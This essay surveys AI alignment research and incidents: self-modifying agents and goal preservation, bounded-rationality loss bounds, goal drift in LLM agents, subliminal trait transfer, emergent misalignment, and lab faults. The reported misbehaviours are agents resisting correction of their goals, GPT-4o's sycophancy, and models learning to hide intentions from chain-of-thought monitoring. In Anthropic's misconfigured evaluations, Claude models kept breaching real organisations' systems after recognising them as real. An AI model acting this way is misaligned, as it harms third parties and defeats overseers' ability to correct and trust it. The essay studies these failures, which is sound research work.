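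Competition also gives developers a reason to loosen the limits. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining capabilities also reduces the value a system can produce. In the dinner example, lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average proxy score from 0.80 to 0.82, and lowering it to 0.001 raises the score to 1. A company that judged its assistant by the proxy would keep lowering *q* until the assistant served shellfish every night.

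Customers would object well before that, which gives the company a commercial reason to stop near *q* = 0.1. Customer pressure works when harm is frequent and visible and falls on people who can switch to another product. It works poorly for a disaster that happens once in a million choices, because a company can loosen its limits and profit for years before anything goes wrong. If the disaster would harm everyone, a company that keeps strict limits is also still exposed to its competitors' systems.

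## How small mistakes in choice can grow when an AI changes itself

An AI that can remove its own limits, as Armstrong feared a satisficer might, could also change its goals. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would avoid changing its goals. He expected such systems to have strong reasons to modify themselves, because improving their software would make them perform better for the rest of their existence. But a modification that altered their goals could make them work against their present goals for just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation, he imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. This would be a disaster by the agent's present values, so it has good reason to protect them.

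Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An agent might have a goal about the contents of its own memory, which it could achieve by changing them. An agent might commit itself to revenge that would leave it worse off, to deter attackers. And an agent might delete parts of its goals to save storage if it didn't expect to need them. He thought this last case unlikely, but it matters for an agent with limited foresight, which can be wrong about what it will need.

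### Why a perfect reasoner can safely change itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step: an action in the world, and the policy it will follow at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies that utility by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step it has to wait, so the value of a plan is

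V = u₁ + γ·u₂ + γ²·u₃ + …,

which can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

One of their examples is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It types the command, because afterwards every position will look perfect.
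- An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if it would keep its current policy. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may do so by accident.
- A "realistic" agent predicts what its future self would do and judges the result by its current utility function. It leaves the command alone, because a future self that was content with any move would win fewer games.

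Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with a perfect policy will only switch to policies that do equally well by its original utility function. If the agent has chosen perfectly up to some step, adopting a worse policy would lower the value of its current choice, and a perfect maximiser never takes the lower-valued of two options. The same reasoning then applies to the next step. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain from it. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

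The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes modification as such. It doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program so that the program reports victories. Under the theorem, the agent also keeps whatever utility function it starts with, so a perfectly rational assistant that buys only lentils would go on doing so. Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist if its designers later try to fix a mistake in that function.

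### What changes when the reasoner is imperfect

The proof needs an agent that never takes the lower-valued option, however small the difference. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model and consider four ways in which an agent can fall short of perfect rationality:

- Poor choice: the agent is an ε-optimiser, which means that its choices are never worse than the best available by more than ε in expected discounted value.
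- Wrong utility: the agent's utility function is off by at most ε in every situation.
- Wrong beliefs: the probability that the agent gives to any set of possible next observations is off by at most ε.
- Wrong discounting: the agent's discount factor γ is lower than γ*, the one people want it to use.

For each imperfection, they ask how much value the agent might lose from step *t* onwards, compared with the best it could do. They restart the discounting at step *t*, so the loss counts in full for the people around at that time.

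The bound for poor choice is their Theorem 7. If the agent will lose δ from step *t* onwards, that loss counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ at step 1, because *t* − 1 steps of discounting lie in between. An ε-optimiser may accept any loss that counts for at most ε at step 1. It may therefore accept

δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1).

This limit grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss. Setting ε to zero recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, except that the guarantee can fail in sequences of events with probability zero.

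Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The maximum value is then 100, so each loss can also be read as a percentage of the maximum.

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Step 1 | Step 501 | Step 701 | Step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 1.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Wrong utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

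An assistant would reach step 918 in two and a half years if it made one decision a day, or in a quarter of an hour if it made one every second. More accurate choices delay the total loss surprisingly little, because each tenfold reduction in ε adds only about 229 steps. With an ε of one in a million, the bound still reaches 100 at step 1,834.

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still loses at most 2. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1 over all future steps, so the agent might overrate its own plan by 1 and underrate the best plan by 1. For example, if one action is worth 1 at every step and another is worth 0.98, an agent that rates both at 0.99 may always take the worse one. Self-modification doesn't add to this loss, because the agent pursues its slightly wrong goal perfectly and so never replaces itself with something that pursues the goal less well. By contrast,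 an agent that starts out 2 points short of the best because it chooses poorly could lose everything by step 391.

This is reassuring only for mild errors in an agent's values. The error can't exceed ε in any situation, so a small ε rules out the narrow spikes that Cross and colleagues use to build catastrophic proxies. Their railway agent values a crash at 1 instead of 0, so its ε is 1. The bound is then 200, twice the most that anyone could lose, so it guarantees nothing. This part of the model also assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser from the beginning, so it can't get better at exploiting its error, as a real self-improving agent could. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result of this kind, in which the true score falls because the proxy differs from the objective, even though the agent never changes its goals.

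The bound for wrong beliefs doesn't grow either, but it is already large at the first step, at 99.5. Prediction errors compound over the period the agent is planning for. If each one-step forecast has a 1% chance of being wrong, a forecast that depends on 100 such steps has a 63% chance of being wrong.

Tětek and colleagues illustrate this with a world that yields a value of 1 at every step until the first accident and nothing afterwards. One action never causes an accident, and another causes one 2% of the time. An agent that believes both carry a 1% risk may always take the dangerous one, and it then loses about two-thirds of the attainable value. The agent optimises perfectly, never modifies itself and misjudges each risk by one percentage point, but the loss is large because the accident is irreversible.

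Random errors do less harm than the worst possible errors, but they don't cancel out, because the agent tends to pick options it has overrated, as the shopping assistant did. In the paper's examples with random errors, the average loss is about 0.5 for wrong utility and 11 for wrong beliefs.

Suppose an agent uses the wrong discount factor, 0.99 instead of the γ* of 0.999 that people want. The maximum value under γ* is 1,000. The agent gives the next 69 steps slightly more weight than all later steps together, so it prefers 69 perfect steps followed by nothing to 69 steps of nothing followed by perfect steps forever. That choice loses people about 867 points, which is close to the worst case. If *k* is the number of upcoming steps that the agent weighs as heavily as all later ones together, the bound on the loss is roughly (2·γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), and it is the same at every step.

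An agent with several of these imperfections can lose at most the sum of the separate bounds. A designer can't reduce all of the bounds by adjusting the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, wrong beliefs cause a loss of at most 17% of the maximum possible, but the bound for poor choice reaches that maximum by step 67. Raising γ delays this deterioration but gives wrong beliefs more time to compound.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

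The growth in Theorem 7 comes entirely from discounting. If an agent instead weighs every step equally up to a fixed end date, a later loss counts in full at step 1, so an ε-optimiser can't lose more than ε on average from any later step onward. But staying within 0.01 of the best total over a million undiscounted steps is a much stricter requirement than the theorem's.

Tětek and colleagues point out that nothing has gone wrong if people care only about discounted value, because the agent still loses at most ε by that measure. The problem arises if people care about the distant future and designers use discounting only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is more likely.

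An agent constructed to come close to the bound acts perfectly up to step 917 and worthlessly from step 918. The figure of 1.5 at step 501 measures future loss. The calculated misalignment can therefore grow exponentially without any gradual decline in behaviour, and someone who checked the agent's record at step 917 would find no fault in it.

A fixed program instructed to stop working at step 918 would do just as badly as this self-modifying agent, and it would also count as an ε-optimiser at step 1. Agents that can't modify themselves are safer only if they meet the ε standard at every step, not just the first. It is reasonable to expect this of a fixed decision procedure, but an agent that can rewrite itself could discard the procedure. Because the standard has to hold at every step, repeating the test matters more than preventing self-modification. If each version had to pass the test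 afresh, the loss could never exceed ε. Even a test every 100 steps would keep it below 0.03. Such a test would have to establish how the program will behave for the rest of its future, which a good record doesn't show.

The theorem also describes the worst case. An ε-optimiser *may* accept a large late loss, but it needs some reason to do so, such as saving storage, as with Omohundro's agent that deletes parts of its goals. If a cousin with a nut allergy will visit the family in three years and the assistant makes one decision a day, even losing all 100 points from the visit onward counts for only 0.0017 points today. The assistant may therefore delete its note about the allergy to save a few bytes. Whether real agents have many reasons like this is an empirical question. Tětek and colleagues expect the analysis to look quite different if large errors are rarer than small ones. A self-improving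 agent might also get better at choosing, which would shrink ε over time.

The bound can be too reassuring because it averages over everything that might happen. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent will adopt a worthless policy if it first sees a certain 1-in-10,000 observation. Its expected loss at step 1 is just under 0.01, so it passes the test. But if that observation occurs, the agent loses everything from step 2 onward. If the result is an irreversible catastrophe, this sudden loss could matter more than slow deterioration, because nobody would have 900 steps in which to notice the problem.

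Two further assumptions make the model pessimistic. The first is that the agent can turn itself into anything at any moment, while a real assistant might be able to edit only its own notes. The bound still applies to such an assistant, but the assistant may be unable to do as badly as the bound allows. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent could extend a limited ability over time by influencing its operators, exploiting bugs or shaping the design of later systems. The second assumption is that no one outside ever corrects the agent, and they treat their result as a reason for more research on corrigibility.

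### Trusting a successor

An agent could try to avoid these losses by refusing to adopt a new version of itself until it had proved that version safe. The "Gödel machine", which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, takes a similar approach, rewriting its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits this approach.

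Suppose Version 1 of the shopping assistant reasons in a formal system Σ that includes arithmetic, and so does Version 2. Version 2 places an order only after proving that the order is within budget. Version 1 can't foresee every order, so it would like to argue generally that whatever Version 2 proves is true. For this, Σ must prove of each relevant statement X that if Σ proves X, then X is true. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) sets out Löb's theorem,

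if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X,

where ⊢ means "proves" and Prov(X) means that X is provable in Σ. So Σ can vouch for a proof of X only if it also proves X itself. Now let X be "1 = 2". If Σ could vouch for all its own proofs, it would prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't do so, and Version 1 can't fully prove the soundness of a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

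Version 1 can avoid the obstacle by choosing a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But if every version did this, each would be a weaker reasoner than the last. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

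Weaver also considers letting the second agent think but not act. Version 2 would propose orders, and Version 1 would decide on them one at a time. In a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. Limiting the successor this way gives up some of the benefit of having one, since Version 1 has to stay involved.

Others change the logic or accept weaker trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent. Paul Christiano and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a system could reason about its own reliability using probabilities instead of proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a partial way around the obstacle and accepts approximate trust in a successor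 over a limited number of steps.

Approximate trust could well be good enough for one handover, but it raises the same difficulty as the ε-optimiser. A guarantee that covers 900 steps gives no protection at step 901. Small risks also add up over many handovers, as they do over a quantilizer's repeated choices.

The Löbian obstacle limits general proofs about successors, but it doesn't show that they will be unsafe. As with the halting problem, specific proofs can still be possible, and Version 1 might prove that Version 2's payment code rejects every order above €200. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a different difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent, human or artificial, may not fully understand its own goals, in which case it doesn't know exactly what to prove about its successor.

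### Goal drift in long-running agents

AI agents built on language models can drift from a goal without rewriting any code. Each decision depends on the text the model reads, which includes its own earlier decisions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this "goal drift" by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and used news articles and emails from stakeholders to push it towards the other goal. The drift score runs from 0 (no drift) to 1 and measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than without it.

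All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for lower emissions. An explicit instruction to ignore the competing goal reduced drift for every model. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word). Arike and colleagues found signs that agents copied the pattern of their earlier actions more as the record grew longer.

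*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, all of which kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure. The one older model, GPT-4o-mini, still drifted. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although they still had the original instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

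In a harder version, where the fund had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that always returned fully to the main goal within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell what GPT-4o-mini had bought earlier. Ordinary obedience did not predict well how models would do. Qwen3-235B followed its main instructions over a conflicting user message more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, yet it often drifted more.

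These experiments are a mild version of the successor problem, since one agent takes over another's unfinished work and treats the record as a guide to what it should do. Thirty steps is too few to show small errors growing without limit, and GPT-5.1 could undo the damage because its instructions still contained the correct goal, which a self-modifying agent might have deleted. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct, a trade-off that Everitt and colleagues had found in theory.

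### Traits that pass between models in training

Agents that learn from their own experience make more lasting changes to themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. It suggests a short round of safety training afterwards as one remedy. However, *SEABench* (2026) argues that comparing agents before and after such changes doesn't establish that the changes caused particular failures, and offers a benchmark designed to trace those failures.

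Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, and traits can pass between them in unexpected ways. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the rest. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" much more often than it did before training.

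Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a model through a small add-on instead of changing all its parameters. Transmission was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, the share of the student model's answers that named wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the prompt included the same opening instructions as in training, but only to 13% without them.

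Other results suggest that the effect is harder to dismiss. Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that traits could pass between models that differed in size, architecture, starting parameters or training data, though sometimes much more strongly in one direction than in the other. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found transfer between different models, but it was substantially weaker than transfer within the same model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences critical of dolphins, and the student still came to favour dolphins. Preferences in these experiments rose by up to 19 percentage points. The trait can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 favourite colours, found that students often picked up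 colours related to the teacher's.

When an AI helps to train its successors, it matters whether such traits grow or fade over generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed three chains in which each model learned from the filtered outputs of the one before. Theorem 7 allows exponential growth, but the trait decayed slowly, and all three chains still expressed it in the tenth generation. One tenth-generation student showed no trace of the trait when it had no opening instructions. But when the researchers applied the internal change from this student's training to the original model, that model showed the trait even without instructions. A tester who questioned the student only without opening instructions would have wrongly concluded that the trait had gone.

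*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour can pass from a teacher model to its student through filtered training data. The researchers could not find what carried it. The unsafe teachers wrote in a distinctive, terse style, but so did harmless teachers, whose students stayed close to normal in the longer tests. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the unsafe teachers' outputs, so which examples remained might itself have carried information. Larger models still passed on the behaviour when the filter removed little, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation. If the selection does carry the trait, a developer could inspect every remaining example, find each one harmless, and still train the behaviour into the next model.

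## How bugs in code and training affect what an AI values

A trait that gets past a developer's filter and into the next model is a bug in the training data. Bugs can also enter in other places, and the table gives an example of each for the shopping assistant.

| Where the bug is | Example | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A stray minus sign rewards higher bills | Looks for the most expensive shops |
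| Training data | Some example orders come from a shop that pads its customers' baskets | Adds things nobody asked for |
| Training environment | The simulated shop never charges for delivery | Orders every item separately |
| Deployment settings | Someone connects a real bank account instead of a test account | Spends real money in what should be a rehearsal |

The first three bugs affect what the assistant learns, so the developer has to correct the code or the data and also retrain the assistant or go back to an earlier version. The wrong bank account changes only what the assistant's actions do. Correcting the setting stops the spending, though it doesn't bring the money back.

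A bug in any of these places can also just break the system. An assistant trained on garbled price lists might order at random or not order at all. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* compares a military drone that can't aim with one that shoots anyone wearing a hat. The drone that can't aim is much safer because it kills people only by coincidence. Similarly, a bug that reduces ability causes harm only by chance, while a bug that changes the goal but not the ability directs all of the system's skill toward the harm. A broken system can still do great damage, as when a grid controller crashes during a storm, but it won't try to get around the engineers who are trying to fix it.

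### The reversed reward of 2019

The best-known bug that changed a model's goal but left its skill intact occurred at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers compared continuations, a reward model learned to predict their judgements, and the language model learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. A KL penalty discouraged text that the original model was unlikely to write. Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

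While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally the model maximises r − β·KL, where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing this whole expression gives −r + β·KL, which rewards bad text but also rewards abandoning ordinary language, so the result is usually gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Two reversals cancel out, which leaves

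−(r + β·KL) = −r − β·KL.

A model that maximises this expression writes the worst text it can while remaining fluent. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model produces four kinds of text with the probabilities shown. Full optimisation then has these results:

| Kind of text | Score | Original model | Correct code | Whole expression reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 1 | 10% | over 99.9% | 0% | under 0.1% |
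| Dull | 0 | 89.9% | under 0.1% | 0% | 4% |
| Explicit | −1 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | 96% |
| One string of gibberish | 0 | 10⁻³⁰ | about 0% | 100% | about 0% |

The real model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The KL penalty is usually a safeguard, but here it made the bug worse by keeping the text readable.

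The researchers were asleep while the model trained, so they noticed the problem only when training had finished. The labellers may well have noticed sooner, but they had no way to stop the run, and because the sign was reversed, their low ratings reinforced the bad outputs. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labellers an equivalent of the Andon cord, which lets workers at Toyota halt a production line.

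The fault was obvious once someone was awake to read the output, but the same project had a less obvious one. Its summarising models, trained on 60,000 human judgements, copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred these copied summaries to ones that people had written, probably because copying is easy to check, and the project's quality controls failed to catch this. The code worked correctly, but the labellers rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted.

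### When a narrow fault has broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that faulty training data on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

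*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control that Betley and colleagues used. When they fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone was not responsible. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would give people unsafe code they hadn't asked for. If so, a reviewer who checks only the code can't tell the harmful data from the harmless data.

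Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then tried to repair the model by shifting its internal activity towards honesty as it generated text. Their two methods raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than before the fine-tuning, but 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers were still misaligned.

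*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation for why the misalignment is so broad. It reports that bad data from four unrelated domains acts on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence that the directions help cause the misalignment.

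Two of the paper's other results are less encouraging for a developer who discovers the fault late. Editing the model's parameters after training did not remove the disposition, and spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased misalignment. A developer therefore can't assume that a few bad examples in each of many areas will do less harm than the same total in one area.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the broad effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. They also tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

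Researchers have replicated emergent misalignment in many model families and sizes, but its extent is harder to establish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned changes. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. If a model gives bad financial advice after fine-tuning, it might have acquired bad aims, or it might have become less capable.

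These researchers chose the bad data deliberately, so their results don't show how often an accidental fault would have the same effect. The breadth of the effect also makes it easier to catch. If a model gives misaligned answers to a quarter of ordinary questions, a tester will notice in an afternoon, even without knowing that the code in its training data was faulty. A fault that affected answers on only one subject would be harder to find.

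### Faults that laboratories have reported

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

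Most of OpenAI's tests before launch gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. It later withdrew the update and said that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

This is a borderline case of a bug, because the code apparently did what its programmers intended, but the thumbs-up was a poor proxy for what was good for users. OpenAI's published specification for its models explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the company still ended up with a system it hadn't meant to build. Withdrawing the update didn't remove the underlying tendency. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, and that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train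 models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality caused the rise by giving higher scores to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion when it was inactive. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused model outputs as training data, so that each round of training made the next round's outputs mention goblins more often. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model had the habit too. The habit was harmless, but a dangerous trait could spread in the same way.

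Other faults make a model harder to supervise. Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, which can reveal an intention to misbehave. If the reward function takes this reasoning as input, the model may learn to leave that intention out, as Baker's coding model often did.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses several such faults in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had disclosed that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

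Redwood Research estimates that auditing 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples contain the fault, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 0.01%, that chance falls to about 1%, and an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. The auditor must also know that the reward function isn't supposed to receive the reasoning.

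It is unclear how much these errors changed the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the errors are not the main reason. Anthropic also relied little on the chain of thought when it assessed the risks. Redwood is more concerned that a company that repeatedly misses such errors may miss a worse one in a more powerful system.

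### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

A fault in an AI system's environment can cause harm without changing the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments.

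Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of a total of three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

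- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then talked itself back into thinking that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though Anthropic would have preferred it to stop sooner.

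Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were doing the task they were given and had false information about where they were. That is fair for most of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. A locksmith hired to break into a film set who realises he is in somebody's house should leave, whatever his instructions say. Although the misconfiguration put the model in that position, its own dispositions determined what it did next.

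The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic regards as cautiously encouraging. But the models faced different situations, and three incidents are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it applies to its public models, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

### Whether faults in values escape repair

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is associated with an argument that bugs in values are more dangerous than bugs in ability because they are less likely to be repaired. The argument has three steps:

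1. A bug that reduces ability lowers the system's performance, so developers notice and fix it. An assistant that misreads prices soon produces a bill that somebody questions.
2. A bug in the system's values may not affect its performance on any test, and might even improve it.
3. A capable system has reason to repair its own weaknesses, whatever it wants, but no reason to repair its values. By those values there is nothing wrong with them.

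The third step follows Omohundro's argument about goal preservation. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about an AI that reflects on its conflicting drives. The AI may well resolve the conflict, but it will use its current drives to decide how. Some people become kinder when they reflect, but this depends on what they are like to begin with.

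The faults that laboratories have reported give some evidence about the first two steps.

| Fault | How it came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward, 2019 | Researchers saw the finished model's output | One training run |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI monitored use and feedback after launch | Two days from full release |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Users complained, and a researcher suspected a pattern | Several months to find the cause |
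| Exposed reasoning, 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report | Long enough to affect three models |
| Misconfigured evaluations, 2026 | Anthropic reviewed old records after a similar incident at OpenAI | About three months |

The GPT-4o update supports the second step, because it passed its tests and pleased its trial users. But it also shows that a fault in values can be discovered quickly, and OpenAI had restored the old version about two days after recognising the problem. The misconfigured evaluations changed no model's values or abilities, yet they went unnoticed for about three months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. How quickly these faults were discovered seems to have depended mainly on whether they produced something an ordinary reader would object to.

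That is only partly reassuring. A table of known faults omits the faults nobody has found, so it makes discovery look easier than it is. If a fault appears only in rare situations, or only when a model has a great deal of power, users would have nothing to complain about until then.

The cases also provide little evidence about the third step. None of the companies' accounts describes a model trying to prevent a repair. OpenAI could withdraw its update by sending users to an older model, and the sycophantic version had no way to object. To protect a fault in its values, a system would have to know that a repair was coming, want to prevent it, and be able to. Capability alone provides only the last of these. A system that also valued accepting correction might help with the repair, unless the bug had damaged that value too.

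Soares predicted in 2022 that AI systems would at some point take a "sharp left turn", when their abilities begin to work far outside the situations they trained in but their alignment does not. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews the debate that followed, including replies by Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge. Pope argues that human evolution provides no evidence for such a turn, and Millidge thinks alignment probably generalises further than capabilities do. On this view, an AI that is reliably motivated to be helpful can apply that motivation in unfamiliar situations. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether people will be supervising the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

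Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a disposition learned from one narrow task can carry over to many others, so a good disposition might carry over too. But the disposition that carried over in those experiments was bad, and it came from training on ordinary-looking code.

### Whether almost right can be worse than completely wrong

If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, an AI with slightly wrong values is about as bad as one that only maximises paperclips. Brian Tomasik thinks the slightly wrong AI could be much worse, a case he calls a "near miss" on his website Reducing Suffering. An AI with nearly human values might create a great many creatures that can suffer, while a paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to.

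His simplest example is an AI built to maximise V, a perfect representation of human values. A cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory, so it maximises −V instead and makes the worst world it can. The more accurately people specified their values, the worse that world is. Similarly, the 2019 bug turned the labellers' instructions about what to avoid into a description of what to write.

Tomasik also gives the human example of an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign who was asked about a fraudulent email in 2016 and typed "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

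In a second, slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in the first example, because the suffering is a side effect rather than something the AI is trying to maximise.

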